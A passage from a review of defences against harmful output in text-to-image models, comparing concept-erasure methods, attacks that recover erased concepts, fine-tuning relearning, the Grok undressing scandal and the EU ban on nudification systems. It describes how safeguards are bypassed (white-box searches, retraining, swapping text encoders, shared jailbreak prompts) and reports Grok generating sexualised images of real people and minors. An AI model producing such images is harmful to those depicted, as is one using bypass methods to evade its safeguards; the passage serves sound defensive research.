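SAFREE beat UCE by more than 20 points on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but was slightly behind it on the newer model. Example-based guidance ranked first on both, but its improvement over no defence fell from 39 points to 24. Good results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 are therefore a reason to test a method on current models, but they don't show how well it will work there.

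### What a good evaluation would report

A good evaluation would give counts and uncertainty as well as percentages. For DES, it would report that the strongest white-box attack succeeded on 26 of 142 prompts (18.3%, 95% interval 12.8% to 25.5%), compared with 136 of 142 without a defence. It would also state the detector and its threshold, the number of pictures per prompt, and how many attempts the attacker had.

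At least two detectors should score the pictures. People should then check a random sample that includes pictures the detectors didn't flag, since checking only the flagged ones can't reveal what the detectors missed. The results should cover each category of harm separately, show how many pictures were off topic and include at least one current generator. Repeated runs would show how much the results depend on the starting noise.

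To measure how much a defence hinders ordinary users, researchers should report false positives on real requests and on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. If they report FID, they should state the reference set and include a more detailed test such as TIFA.

Researchers could publish the detector scores for every prompt without releasing the images. Others could then try a different threshold, or compare two defences prompt by prompt, without generating the harmful images again.

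## Do the defences hold against people who try to defeat them?

Most defences block the majority of ordinary requests, and the best also stop nearly all ready-made adversarial prompts. People who can examine the model's weights get past the defences more often. Further training can bring back an erased concept, even if the training images show something else.

### Four kinds of opponent

How well a defence works depends on what the attacker can do. Researchers describe the attacker's abilities in a threat model, and their threat models fall roughly into four levels.

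| Opponent | What they do | Defences whose developers report resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Makes requests without trying to defeat anything | Nearly all |
| Persistent user without the weights (black-box attacker) | Rewords requests, tries repeatedly and copies prompts that worked elsewhere | GuardT2I, SAFREE, AdvUnlearn, DES, TEA |
| Person with the weights who leaves them unchanged (white-box attacker) | Uses the model's internal calculations to search for inputs that work | STEREO, AdvUnlearn, AEGIS, DES, TEA |
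| Person who retrains the model | Changes the weights | A few methods designed for this purpose |

Users who aren't trying to defeat erasure can still get an erased concept by chance. Each picture starts from new random noise, and *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) reports that erasure may work for some noise samples and fail for others. Training for longer could fix this but might damage other pictures, so the paper proposes focusing training on the samples that still produce the concept.

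Lee and colleagues tested nudity erasure in Stable Diffusion 1.4 against three kinds of prompt. They compared existing methods with their own text-encoder method, High-Level Representation Misdirection (HiRM). The table shows how often each model produced nudity.

| Method | Real users' requests (I2P) | Ready-made adversarial prompts | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 17.8% | 67.9% | 78.2% |
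| ESD | 3.8% | 57.4% | 74.7% |
| UCE | 0.9% | 11.6% | 35.2% |
| MACE | 1.2% | 1.6% | 41.0% |
| RECE | 0.6% | 0.4% | 21.8% |
| SalUn | 0.6% | 0.9% | 9.8% |
| HiRM | 0.7% | 3.3% | 19.0% |

MACE and RECE seem to stop almost all attacks until the attacker has the model's weights. Part of the rise across the columns comes from differences between the tests, because the prompts vary and the I2P test counted fewer body parts as nudity. But the undefended model's rate is only slightly higher in the last column than in the one before it, so most of MACE's increase from 1.6% to 41.0% probably comes from the attacker's access to the weights.

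The ready-made prompts are a poor substitute for testing against a persistent user. Researchers published them in 2024, before HiRM existed, so they can't include an adaptive attack (one designed with knowledge of the defence). *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (gen-ai.news, 2026) summarises an October 2026 Ars Technica report that researchers had got recent OpenAI and Google image models to produce nude pictures despite their safeguards.

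In the usual white-box test, the attacker can read the model's weights but not change them. This is most realistic when a website runs a publicly available model, because an attacker could study their own copy and use what they learned on the site.

Access to the weights also matters for pictures of real people. Farashah and colleagues erased ten celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with several methods. One of these, GLoCE, gives the denoiser a small module for each erased person, and the module switches on when that person starts to appear. With ordinary prompts, a face-recognition program identified the erased celebrity in 5.2% of GLoCE's pictures, but a white-box attack succeeded 38% of the time. The same attack succeeded 92% of the time against ESD, 76% against UCE, 6% against both AdvUnlearn and DES, and 4% against TEA. Each of these attack rates comes from 50 pictures, so the difference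 between 4% and 6% is a single picture. In its own nudity test, DES let through about 18% of white-box attacks.

### Removed or only hidden?

An attack that brings back an erased concept suggests that the model still knew how to draw it. One way to see how this can happen is to write the probability that a model draws picture x for prompt y as

P(x | y) ∝ P(x) P(y | x)

Lu and colleagues, in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two ways to erase a concept. Destruction-based removal lowers P(x), the probability that the model generates picture x, for every picture that shows the concept, so no prompt is likely to produce one. Guidance-based avoidance lowers only P(y | x), the link between those pictures and their usual words y, so a different input may still produce them.

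To tell them apart, the researchers looked for traces of ten kinds of object and three artistic styles in edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. In one test, they searched for an input that would bring a removed concept back. In another, the edited model finished a picture that the original model had started. They also used extra randomness during generation.

The next table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept and how often it recognised other concepts that the edit should not have affected. Lee and colleagues later ran two of the tests on HiRM.

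| Method | Concept named in prompt | Input search | Picture completion | Added randomness | Other concepts (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 36.5% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
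| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 52.2% |
| HiRM | – | – | 9.4% | 7.0% | 81.1% |

All seven older methods appear to work when the prompt only names the concept. But the input search recovers the concept in most pictures from models treated with UCE, ESD-x or RECE, which suggests that these three methods mainly hide it rather than remove it.

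Gradient ascent trains the model to draw the unwanted concept badly. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to draw the concept better, then moves the original model's weights in the opposite direction. These two methods and STEREO leave much less of the concept for attackers to recover, but they also do the most damage to the model's ability to draw other concepts.

A powerful search can itself supply some of the missing information, so a high recovery rate doesn't prove that the model kept all of it. Running the same search on a model that was never trained on the concept would show how much the search contributes.

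No single test finds every way to bring back an erased concept. Task Vector resisted the input search, but when Lu and colleagues hid part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, the edited model filled in a recognisable version. STEREO's recovery rate in the picture-completion test rose from 3.2% to 21.2% when the original model generated more of the picture first. In some cases, adding randomness brought back a church after the input searches had failed.

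Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that added randomness gives an erased concept some chance of returning. The proof assumes that traces of the concept remain, which is the point in dispute, and doesn't establish how large the chance is.

The images a model produces in place of an erased concept are another clue to whether the concept was removed or only hidden. As erasure got stronger, gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to produce similar replacements, while both versions of ESD produced varied ones. Lu and colleagues interpret consistent replacements as a sign of removal, because the prompt still steers the model towards the concept and the model produces the closest image it can. They note that hiding a concept can also lead to consistent replacements, so this is weaker evidence than successfully recovering the concept.

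### What HiRM shows

HiRM changes only the first layer of CLIP's text encoder, but it measures success at the last layer. Let h be the last layer's output for one token of a prompt that names the unwanted concept, and t the output that the developer wants instead. Training minimises

loss = average over tokens of ‖h − k t‖²

where k is a strength setting. The target t can be a random direction or the output for a broader concept, such as "painting" for "Van Gogh". Nudity has no obvious broader concept, so Lee and colleagues start with the output for a prompt about nudity and subtract the difference between prompts with and without it. The results above come from the version with these chosen targets, not the one with random directions.

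In the two recovery tests, the erased concept reappeared in 9.4% and 7.0% of HiRM's pictures, compared with 42.7% and 21.9% for UCE. Gradient ascent and STEREO resisted recovery even better, but the classifier recognised only about 52% of their pictures of other concepts, compared with 81.1% for HiRM. HiRM therefore offers a much better balance between resisting recovery and keeping other abilities. The comparison isn't exact, because Lee and colleagues took the older methods' results from the earlier study. The tests also covered only objects and styles, not nudity.

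But HiRM edits only the text encoder, so what the denoiser learned about the concept remains intact. A low recovery rate in these tests therefore shows only that a concept is hard to recover with the methods used.

### Relearning

Relearning is the return of an erased concept after further training. Someone can cause it deliberately, but an honest developer can also cause it by accident when fine-tuning a model (training it a little more for a particular purpose). *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that leading safety methods largely stop working after fine-tuning, even on entirely harmless data.

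This can happen because a model uses many of the same weights to draw different things. Training moves the weights a small distance against g, the gradient of the new task's loss. Let r be the gradient of a second loss, which is low when the model draws the erased concept well. A training step of size a changes the second loss by about

−a (g · r)

If g · r is positive, the second loss falls and the model gets better at drawing the erased concept. With g = (2, 1), r = (1, −1) and a = 0.1, the second loss falls by 0.1. One step makes little difference, but many can undo the erasure.

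In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) erased each of two harmless concepts, Van Gogh's style and golf balls, from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then measured how soon it returned when they trained the model on pictures of other things. They tested the model at ten checkpoints, numbered 0 to 9, and counted a concept as back when a classifier recognised it in at least 30% of pictures and the CLIP score had nearly reached the original model's.

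After erasure with ESD-u, fine-tuning on only 50 pictures brought golf balls back, while Van Gogh's style did not return until checkpoint 6. Aladawi and colleagues suggest that the style took longer because it is spread across many parts of the network, so training has to restore more of them. With ESD-x, which edits only the cross-attention layers, golf balls returned at checkpoint 4, but the style did not return during the test. ESD-u's erasure may be easier to undo because ESD-u changes the weights that ordinary fine-tuning updates.

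Many defence papers, including those on TEA and OPSD-Erase, leave out relearning. Farashah and colleagues acknowledge this omission and list resistance to relearning as future work. Lee and colleagues intend HiRM for services where the provider controls the model.

Leaving relearning out of the tests is reasonable for a hosted service, but it is an obvious threat to an open-weight model, and a low attack success rate in tests without relearning doesn't measure that threat. A realistic test would often require training on harmful material, which may be one reason researchers use golf balls and painters instead.

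### Defences built to survive later training

*Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) tries to discourage people from retraining a model to restore an erased concept. According to Aladawi and colleagues, the method simulates this relearning during training, so that the finished model loses related harmless concepts if someone tries to restore the erased one. This may deter a person who wants a useful model, but it can also harm an honest developer's model if their fine-tuning happens to resemble an attack.

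ResAlign, the method of Li and colleagues, also prepares for later training, but it aims to keep the model safe afterwards rather than to make it break. Its developers represent fine-tuning as a search for new weights that suit the new task and stay close to the old ones. In the usual form of this calculation, known as a Moreau envelope, the new weights φ are those that minimise

L(φ) + ‖φ − θ‖² / (2λ)

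Here θ is the weights before fine-tuning, L is the loss on the new task, and λ controls how far the weights can move. For a single weight with θ = 1, L = (φ − 3)² and λ = 0.5, the sum is (φ − 3)² + (φ − 1)², which is lowest at φ = 2. The fine-tuned weight ends up halfway between its old value, 1, and the value that minimises the loss on the new task, 3.

The developer then adjusts θ so that the model is still safe at φ. The formula reduces the computation this takes, because the program doesn't have to trace the effect of every fine-tuning step. ResAlign repeats this process for many plausible kinds of fine-tuning, so that its protection doesn't depend on guessing the exact one.

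Aladawi and colleagues' defence, Projected Gradient Unlearning, adds a short round of training to a model that another method has already edited. The developer first chooses concepts that look like the erased one, such as ping-pong balls, pearls and eggs for a golf ball. The program runs the model on those concepts and finds the main directions in which each layer's activations vary. It then trains the model for 100 more steps, removing from each gradient the part that lies along those directions:

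g ← g − gP, where P = MMᵀ

The columns of M are the main directions, each with length 1 and at right angles to the others. SAFREE uses the same kind of projection to remove the unsafe part of an embedding. In the table below, "recognised" is the share of pictures in which the classifier detected the erased concept.

| Concept and erasure method | Returned without hardening | Returned with hardening | Recognised without hardening | Recognised with hardening |
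|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh, ESD-u | Checkpoint 6 | No | 71.4% | 28.6% |
| Van Gogh, UCE | No | No | 24% | 14% |
| Golf ball, ESD-u | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 4 | 75.0% | 40.0% |
| Golf ball, ESD-x | Checkpoint 4 | Checkpoint 4 | 55.0% | – |
| Golf ball, Receler | No | No | 20% | 25% |

Receler, an erasure method that adds small adversarially trained modules to the denoiser, kept both concepts out on its own. When Aladawi and colleagues used other sports balls as the similar concepts, instead of round, white objects, the golf ball returned at checkpoint 2 rather than checkpoint 4. The method took about six minutes, compared with two hours for Meta-Unlearning, and ran on much cheaper hardware.

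Aladawi and colleagues describe the first result in the table as complete protection, but the recognition rate of 28.6% is only just below their 30% threshold. The percentages for Van Gogh would fit a test of about 21 pictures in which the classifier recognised the style in six, and one more would have put the rate above 30%. Just after erasure, the classifier had recognised the style in only about 5% of pictures, so a good deal of the style had come back.

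The claim that later training "cannot undo" the erasure is also too strong. The algorithm restricts the developer's training steps but not those of someone who downloads the model, and two of the hardened models produced golf balls again. Hardening also can't repair a failed erasure. UCE left golf balls recognisable in 80% of pictures from the start, and the rate reached 95% with or without hardening.

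These tests used unrelated training pictures, so they measure accidental relearning. Deliberately training a model on the forbidden content is a much more direct way to restore it. The finding that a defence delays the return of golf balls is therefore encouraging for honest developers, but it is weak evidence of how long the defence would stop someone determined to restore sexual content.

### Is an imperfect barrier worth having?

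*HOSE* (2026), another paper on concept erasure, calls filters and data cleaning "a necessary first line of defense" but notes that people can often bypass them. The argument for such barriers is that they make misuse take more time and skill. Many people who want a harmful picture have little of either, and some will give up after a few failures.

Several weak defences can also work better than one. On the FLUX.1-dev model, adversarial prompts from one set succeeded 41.1% of the time against ESD alone and 12.6% when Lee and colleagues added HiRM. The CLIP score on harmless captions barely changed. But combining defences doesn't always help. When they added HiRM to a different erasure method, the success rate of another set of prompts rose from 3.2% to 4.4%.

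A hosted service can make each failed attempt risky as well. Suppose that every attempt succeeds with probability p, and that the provider closes the account after a failed attempt with probability d. The chance of succeeding before losing the account is

p / [p + (1 − p)d]

With p = 1% and d = 10%, the chance of eventual success is about 9%. For someone working offline, d is zero, so success is certain in the long run. The same defence can therefore be useful on a hosted service but only delay someone using a home computer.

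The case against relying on barriers is that only one person has to find a way through, and others can copy it. If finding a bypass takes 100 hours and 10,000 people use it, that is 36 seconds of searching per person. Similarly, someone who restores an erased concept in an open-weight model can publish the result for everyone else to download. Bypasses can also work on more than one service. The security company Mindgard found that a prompt that made ChatGPT produce graphic sexual and violent images also worked on Grok, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026).

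A shared bypass matters more the longer the developer takes to close it. In a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, researchers said they had told OpenAI in May 2026 about a prompt that produced forbidden images and received only an automated reply. They believed OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they found the block easy to get around. OpenAI took further action after the BBC contacted it. In TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible*, Rumman Chowdhury of the non-profit Humane Intelligence called securing such systems a "cat-and-mouse game".

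The provider of a hosted model can at least keep responding to new attacks, since every user gets the updated filters at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a stronger version, but people who have the old one can keep using and sharing it. The argument that barriers make misuse harder is therefore much stronger for hosted services, provided the company responds quickly. For open-weight models, it applies mainly to people who don't know where to find an unprotected copy, and finding one may take little effort. AInauten's *Hugging Face is being used to easily undress women and children* reports that AI Forensics, a European non-profit, found that seven of the nine top image-editing models on Hugging Face readily followed simple requests to undress women.

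## When does a defence reduce misuse in practice?

A defence reduces misuse if the people who want harmful pictures have to go through it, can't find a way past it, and don't get the same pictures somewhere else. Tests with fixed prompts partly measure how easily people get past it, but they don't measure the other two conditions.

### A test, a service and the world

A lower attack success rate (ASR) in a paper means that a model produced fewer harmful pictures from a particular set of prompts. A service that installs the defence may not give its users fewer harmful pictures, because they write their own prompts and keep trying. Even if it does, people may not suffer less harm overall. If a boy can't get a fake nude of a classmate from one app but gets it from another, the classmate is no better off, even though the first app's figures improve.

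A test with fixed prompts is enough to support a claim about the model. A claim about the service needs counts of harmful pictures before and after the change, using the same definition both times. A claim about overall harm also needs some measure of what blocked users did next, which researchers rarely have.

### A simple estimate

The number of harmful pictures that a defence prevents is roughly

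prevented = N × (p₀ − p₁) × (1 − e)

N is the number of harmful pictures that people try to get from the defended system. Ten rewordings of a request for the same picture count as one attempt. p₀ is the share of attempts that would succeed without the defence, and p₁ is the share that succeed with it, so p₀ − p₁ is the share that the defence blocks. e is the share of blocked people who get their picture elsewhere.

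The table applies this to a hosted service and an open-weight model with the same defence. All the numbers in it are invented.

| | Hosted service | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful pictures that people want each month | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of attempts that meet the defence | 100% | 10% |
| Attempts that meet the defence (N) | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Success rate without the defence (p₀) | 80% | 80% |
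| Success rate with it, after rewording (p₁) | 30% | 30% |
| Blocked attempts | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of blocked users who don't succeed elsewhere (1 − e) | 60% | 20% |
| Harmful pictures prevented | 30,000 | 1,000 |

Without a defence, people would get 80,000 harmful pictures in each case. The defence prevents 37.5% of them on the hosted service and 1.25% on the open-weight model, where most misusers run an unprotected version and most of the rest can find one.

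The hosted service also shows how much the three claims can differ. Suppose the developer tests the defence with a fixed set of prompts, which succeed 10% of the time. The ASR then falls from 80% to 10%, a cut of 87.5%. Misusers get 30,000 pictures from the service instead of 80,000, a cut of 62.5%. Blocked users get another 20,000 elsewhere, so the total falls only to 50,000.

For the open-weight model, applying the defence to more attempts would help more than strengthening it. Halving the success rate of attempts that face the defence, from 30% to 15%, would prevent 300 more pictures than now, while raising the share of attempts that face it from 10% to 20% would prevent 1,000 more than now.

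Because the estimate is a product, a defence has to meet several conditions at once:

- An operator has to deploy it. If nobody does, N is zero.
- Misusers must be unable to remove it. Those who can remove it drop out of N.
- It has to survive adaptation. The p₁ that matters is the success rate after people have learned what works.
- The substitutes have to be worse, meaning slower, costlier, riskier or less convincing. Otherwise e is close to 1.
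- Its cost must not lead operators to turn it off, which would bring N back to zero.

The formula treats N as fixed, but an easy tool can tempt people who would never have looked for a harder one. It also counts every picture equally, but a fake nude that a whole school sees does more harm than one that only its maker sees.

### Who controls the model

In the HiRM paper's ethics statement, Lee and colleagues limit the intended use of their retrained text encoder to "provider- or platform-controlled deployments". This limit matters because the protection depends on which text encoder the model uses. In their tests on FLUX.1-dev, replacing the model's CLIP text encoder with the HiRM version cut the success rate of one set of adversarial prompts from 88.4% to 37.9%.

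A website that runs FLUX could install the new encoder and get that reduction for every visitor. Someone who runs FLUX at home can put the original encoder back, so for that person p₀ − p₁ is zero, no matter how well HiRM does in tests.

Operators who control a model can reduce misuse only if they use defences, and they have reasons not to. Defences can slow generation, drive away paying customers or make harmless images worse. A company may even see permissiveness as a selling point, as with Grok.

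### What Grok allowed

xAI's chatbot Grok has its own website and app, and it also answers people publicly on the social network X, which belongs to the same group. In August 2025, xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" on the website that could produce adult content, including full nudity. On X, users could reply to somebody's photograph with a request to change it, and Grok would post the edited picture in the thread. Requests to undress people increased through December, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). Users had no defence to get round, because simple, direct requests worked.

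Use of the image feature surged on 29 December, shortly after Elon Musk announced that users could edit any picture on X with one click. In *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, estimated that the feature produced about 3 million sexualised pictures in the 11 days to 8 January, or 190 a minute. The Center drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million pictures produced in that period, and a classifier labelled 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised. The classifier had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 95%.

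With a sample that large, chance alone would move the total by only about 30,000 either way. The sample also included 101 sexualised pictures of people who appeared to be children, which scales up to about 23,000. That estimate is less certain because it is based on fewer pictures, and chance alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

The definition matters much more than the sampling error. The Center counted photorealistic pictures of people in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or in sexual poses or situations. It didn't examine the prompts or the original photographs, so it couldn't tell how many of the estimated 3 million sexualised pictures showed real people who hadn't consented, or how many started from photographs that were already sexualised.

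### What changed after the restrictions

On 9 January, X limited Grok's image replies to paying subscribers. The standalone app still let people generate pictures for free (Bloomberg, *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content*, 2026). On 14 January, X announced further measures to stop Grok undressing real people (Kapoor, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, 2026).

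AI Forensics has the best before-and-after figures. Between 25 December and 1 January, 53% of the 20,000 Grok pictures it collected from X showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people were women. By 13–14 January, the share of pictures showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10%.

That is a large fall in harmful output from one system, but its cause is unclear. AI Forensics had already seen the fall by 14 January, so the measures X announced that day can't explain it unless X introduced them before announcing them. The paywall came earlier and changed who was making the pictures. Subscribers with verified accounts made 22% of them before the paywall and nearly all of them afterwards. X may also have adjusted Grok without saying so.

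The figures are also shares of pictures, but the harm depends more on the number. If subscribers kept making pictures at the same rate and nobody else signed up, the paywall would have cut the total number of pictures by 78%. Combined with the lower share, that would mean over 95% fewer pictures of people in minimal attire. Some users surely did sign up, so the real reduction was probably smaller. AI Forensics objected that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability".

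People could still use Grok's own website and app, which the same company runs. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok there and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. On 20 January, it reported that Grok could still make sexualised images of people. Anyone who wanted more explicit content than X had ever allowed could get it by changing apps, so the fall on X doesn't show that total misuse fell by as much.

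### Two months later

In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) measured the misuse that remained on X. Between 19 February and 27 March, they collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok, roughly a random sample. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and they could still retrieve the images from 50,041. A vision-language model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for an intimate image of a real person and received it. A human annotator confirmed 1,526 of these, or 3.05% of the conversations with retrievable images. Excluding the 57 in which users presented themselves as the person pictured lowers the share to 2.94%.

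The true share may be somewhat higher. To validate the model, three of the researchers checked 100 conversations that it had flagged and 100 that it hadn't. Their results are consistent with one missed case among the unflagged ones. At that rate, the roughly 47,000 unflagged conversations would contain another 470 or so cases, bringing the share to about 4%. But one case is too few to estimate the rate precisely, and it could easily be much lower or a few times higher. The study also leaves out pictures that users or X had already deleted.

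The 65%, 10% and 3% figures measure different things, so they cannot be read as a steady decline. The Center counted every sexualised picture, AI Forensics counted minimal clothing, and Fontana and colleagues counted only cases where a user had asked for an intimate image and Grok had complied. The last figure does show that the abuse continued. Confirmed cases appeared throughout the five weeks, making up more than 4% of image conversations on several days and slightly over 6% on one.

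The requests also differed from those in most laboratory tests. Three quarters of the confirmed conversations combined at least two kinds of edit, such as more revealing clothes and a new pose. Many of these edits would look innocent on their own, so a prompt filter that checks one sentence at a time will miss some of them. An ASR measured on single text prompts is also a poor guide to how often a series of edits succeeds.

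A small group of users accounted for much of the abuse. Of the 839 users behind the 1,526 cases, 170 had more than one case and were responsible for 56.2% of the total. The nine most active alone were responsible for 20.3%. The other 669 users appear only once, although some may have made requests that the sample missed. Suspending the nine most active users' accounts might have prevented a fifth of the cases, at least until those users opened new ones. A hosted provider can suspend accounts without improving its filters.

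### Modified open-weight models

Someone blocked on a hosted service can turn to open-weight models, many of which other people have already adapted to produce the kind of content the service blocks. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched two large model-sharing sites, Hugging Face and Civitai, and found almost 35,000 public model variants built to depict identifiable people. Nearly all of them were on Civitai. Users had downloaded the variants about 15 million times since November 2022.

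Most of the variants are LoRAs, small add-ons to a base model's weights. The variants depict people ranging from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Hawkins and colleagues looked more closely at about 2,000 deepfake variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux and found that 96% depicted women, with no sign that any of the women had consented.

These numbers measure supply, not how many fake nudes people made. The researchers generated no pictures, for ethical reasons, and judged each variant by its name, description and tags. Many descriptions pointed to sexual use even though both sites' terms forbid it. The numbers may overstate misuse, because some people presumably downloaded a celebrity's likeness for a joke or a fan picture. They may also understate it, because people can make any number of pictures from one download and the count leaves out variants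 shared privately.

Add-ons also weaken the case for erasing people from a base model. A developer can erase a hundred celebrities before release, but an add-on can supply a face that the model no longer draws, or one it never learned. The erasure doesn't protect private individuals, because it covers only celebrities. Erasing nudity is more useful, since an add-on that supplies only a face doesn't restore the model's ability to draw nudity, though further training can.

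Developers' decisions about what to release affect this supply. Hawkins and colleagues report that the creation of deepfake variants sped up after Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024. This suggests that deepfake makers quickly adopt better base models, though the timing doesn't prove that Flux caused the increase, and the study doesn't compare developers who released their models with different safeguards. Because people can still use the older models in circulation, a defence on a new model matters most when that model is clearly better.

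The sites that host variants have some of the control the original developer has lost. They can remove a variant or refuse to list it, which makes it harder to find even if copies survive.

### Would the harm have happened anyway?

The marginal-risk argument holds that we should judge a model by the harm it adds to what people could already do with other tools. By the same reasoning, a defence should get credit only for preventing harm that people wouldn't have caused with those tools anyway. If an equally good unprotected generator is easy to get, e is close to 1 and the defence prevents almost nothing, while its false positives still inconvenience everyone else. The thousands of model variants on Civitai make this a serious objection.

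There is some direct evidence that this kind of abuse moves elsewhere when somebody blocks it. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied two events in spring 2025. On 28 April, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images, real or generated, without consent. Within a week, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for fake sexual images, shut down after a service provider dropped it.

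The researchers then applied a method called synthetic control to three other forums, using activity in sections for other pornography to predict how active the deepfake sections would have been without the two events. They found no sign that the events had suppressed deepfakes. On all three forums, deepfake activity stayed level with the prediction or rose above it, and the increases lasted.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the events moved the activity without reducing it overall. That is plausible, but the study can't show how much moved because it doesn't compare the activity lost with MrDeepfakes to the activity gained elsewhere. The total could have fallen even as the three forums grew. On one forum, the increase began before either event. The law also had little force at the time, because its requirement that platforms remove such images took effect only in May 2026. The events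 also affected where people share pictures, whereas a generator's safeguards affect whether people can make them.

*It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of the communities that produce these images, gives another reason why misuse persists. Forum members know that liability under the Act falls on platforms and the people who share images, so those who teach the techniques, promote tools or request pictures carry on.

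Friction, in the form of extra steps, may deter casual misusers, and the Grok scandal offers some evidence for this. Fontana and colleagues point out that before Grok, a person had to find a tool, give it a photograph, generate the picture in private and then post it somewhere else. On X, a single public reply did all of this. Nudity apps and modified models had existed for years, but the surge in these images came when the process took one step. If the existing tools had served these users just as well, a more convenient one should have made much less difference.

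This is good evidence that convenience increases abuse, though the novelty and publicity of the trend must have contributed too. It is weaker evidence that removing that convenience reduces abuse by the same amount, because by then people had learned what was possible and seen others doing it. Nobody appears to have tracked the users whom X blocked in January, so their value of e is unknown.

The two arguments apply to different people. Members of a deepfake forum have the skill, the motive and people to ask for help, so most of them will find another tool, but a teenager acting on impulse may not. In the invented example above, the hosted service prevents 30,000 pictures if 60% of blocked users give up, but only 2,500 if 5% do. The mix of users therefore matters as much as the quality of the defence, and a service with millions of daily users probably has far more casual misusers than a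 forum does.

Marginal risk also depends on what other providers do. If one of ten equally good services without safeguards adds a defence, its blocked users can go to the other nine, so the defence achieves little. Each of the ten could give this reason for doing nothing. But if all ten add the defence, users have to find and run a model themselves, and many will not. A defence that has little effect when one provider adopts it can therefore have a large effect as a common standard, which is one argument for requiring it by law.

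### What EU law requires

The EU adopted such a requirement in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends its AI Act. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) called the measure direct fallout from the Grok scandal. The requirement took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

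The amendment covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material. A provider may not put an AI system on the EU market if either of these is true:

- The system's intended purpose is to produce such material.
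- The system's design or capabilities make such material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

Without safeguards, most general-purpose image generators can produce such material, so whether their providers comply with the regulation depends on the safeguards they use. These must reliably prevent the material, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and the provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report. Examples in the regulation's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, include cleaning the training data, prompt guardrails, output filters and abuse detection.

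Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. The assessment must cover foreseeable ways to bypass them that need no significant technical modification. A provider that tests only ordinary prompts would therefore struggle to show that it complies. But the text sets no maximum success rate and names no test, so regulators and courts will have to decide how much reduction is sufficient.

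Deployers, the Act's term for people and organisations that use a system, break the ban only if they use it to make such material. Generating a nude by accident doesn't break the ban, and neither does lawfully using a system that its provider should have protected better. The provider of a system meant to make intimate images of real people with their consent needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent.

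The ban covers less than what angered the public about Grok. It excludes realistic pictures of partly undressed people when they reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. Editing a stranger's photograph to show them in an ordinary bikini would usually fall outside the ban, although the Center for Countering Digital Hate would count the result as sexualised and the stranger might feel humiliated. The ban would apply if the bikini were transparent and exposed the body. According to the recitals, these limits keep the interference with free expression proportionate.

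For open-weight models, much depends on what counts as a "significant technical modification", which the amendment doesn't define. Removing a separate safety checker takes so little effort that a provider could hardly rely on the checker as its only safeguard. Retraining a model whose training data contained no nudity looks much more like a significant modification. Replacing the text encoder lies somewhere between the two. When people get round the safeguards, the provider has to take reasonable corrective measures. Under the recitals, what is reasonable depends on how the provider released the system, including as open source. The recitals don't specify what a developer should do about copies it can no longer reach.

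The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). That changes the cost condition, because a large provider that switches off a safeguard to please its customers now risks a fine as well as bad publicity. Enforcement is less certain. *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban. The regulation lets the Commission itself supervise AI systems embedded in very large online platforms, such as Grok on X, so gaps in national enforcement should matter most for smaller nudity apps.

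## Can research on defences itself be misused, and when does it need safeguards?

Researchers who propose a defence often publish code, a modified model, lists of unsafe prompts or a detector with their papers, and some of these could help people who want harmful images. Most defence papers, including the one on Distorting Embedding Space (DES), a retrained text encoder, give such people little they can't already get, so these papers need few safeguards. A detector trained on real abuse images needs far more, as does a new list of prompts that defeat a live service.

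### What NeurIPS asks

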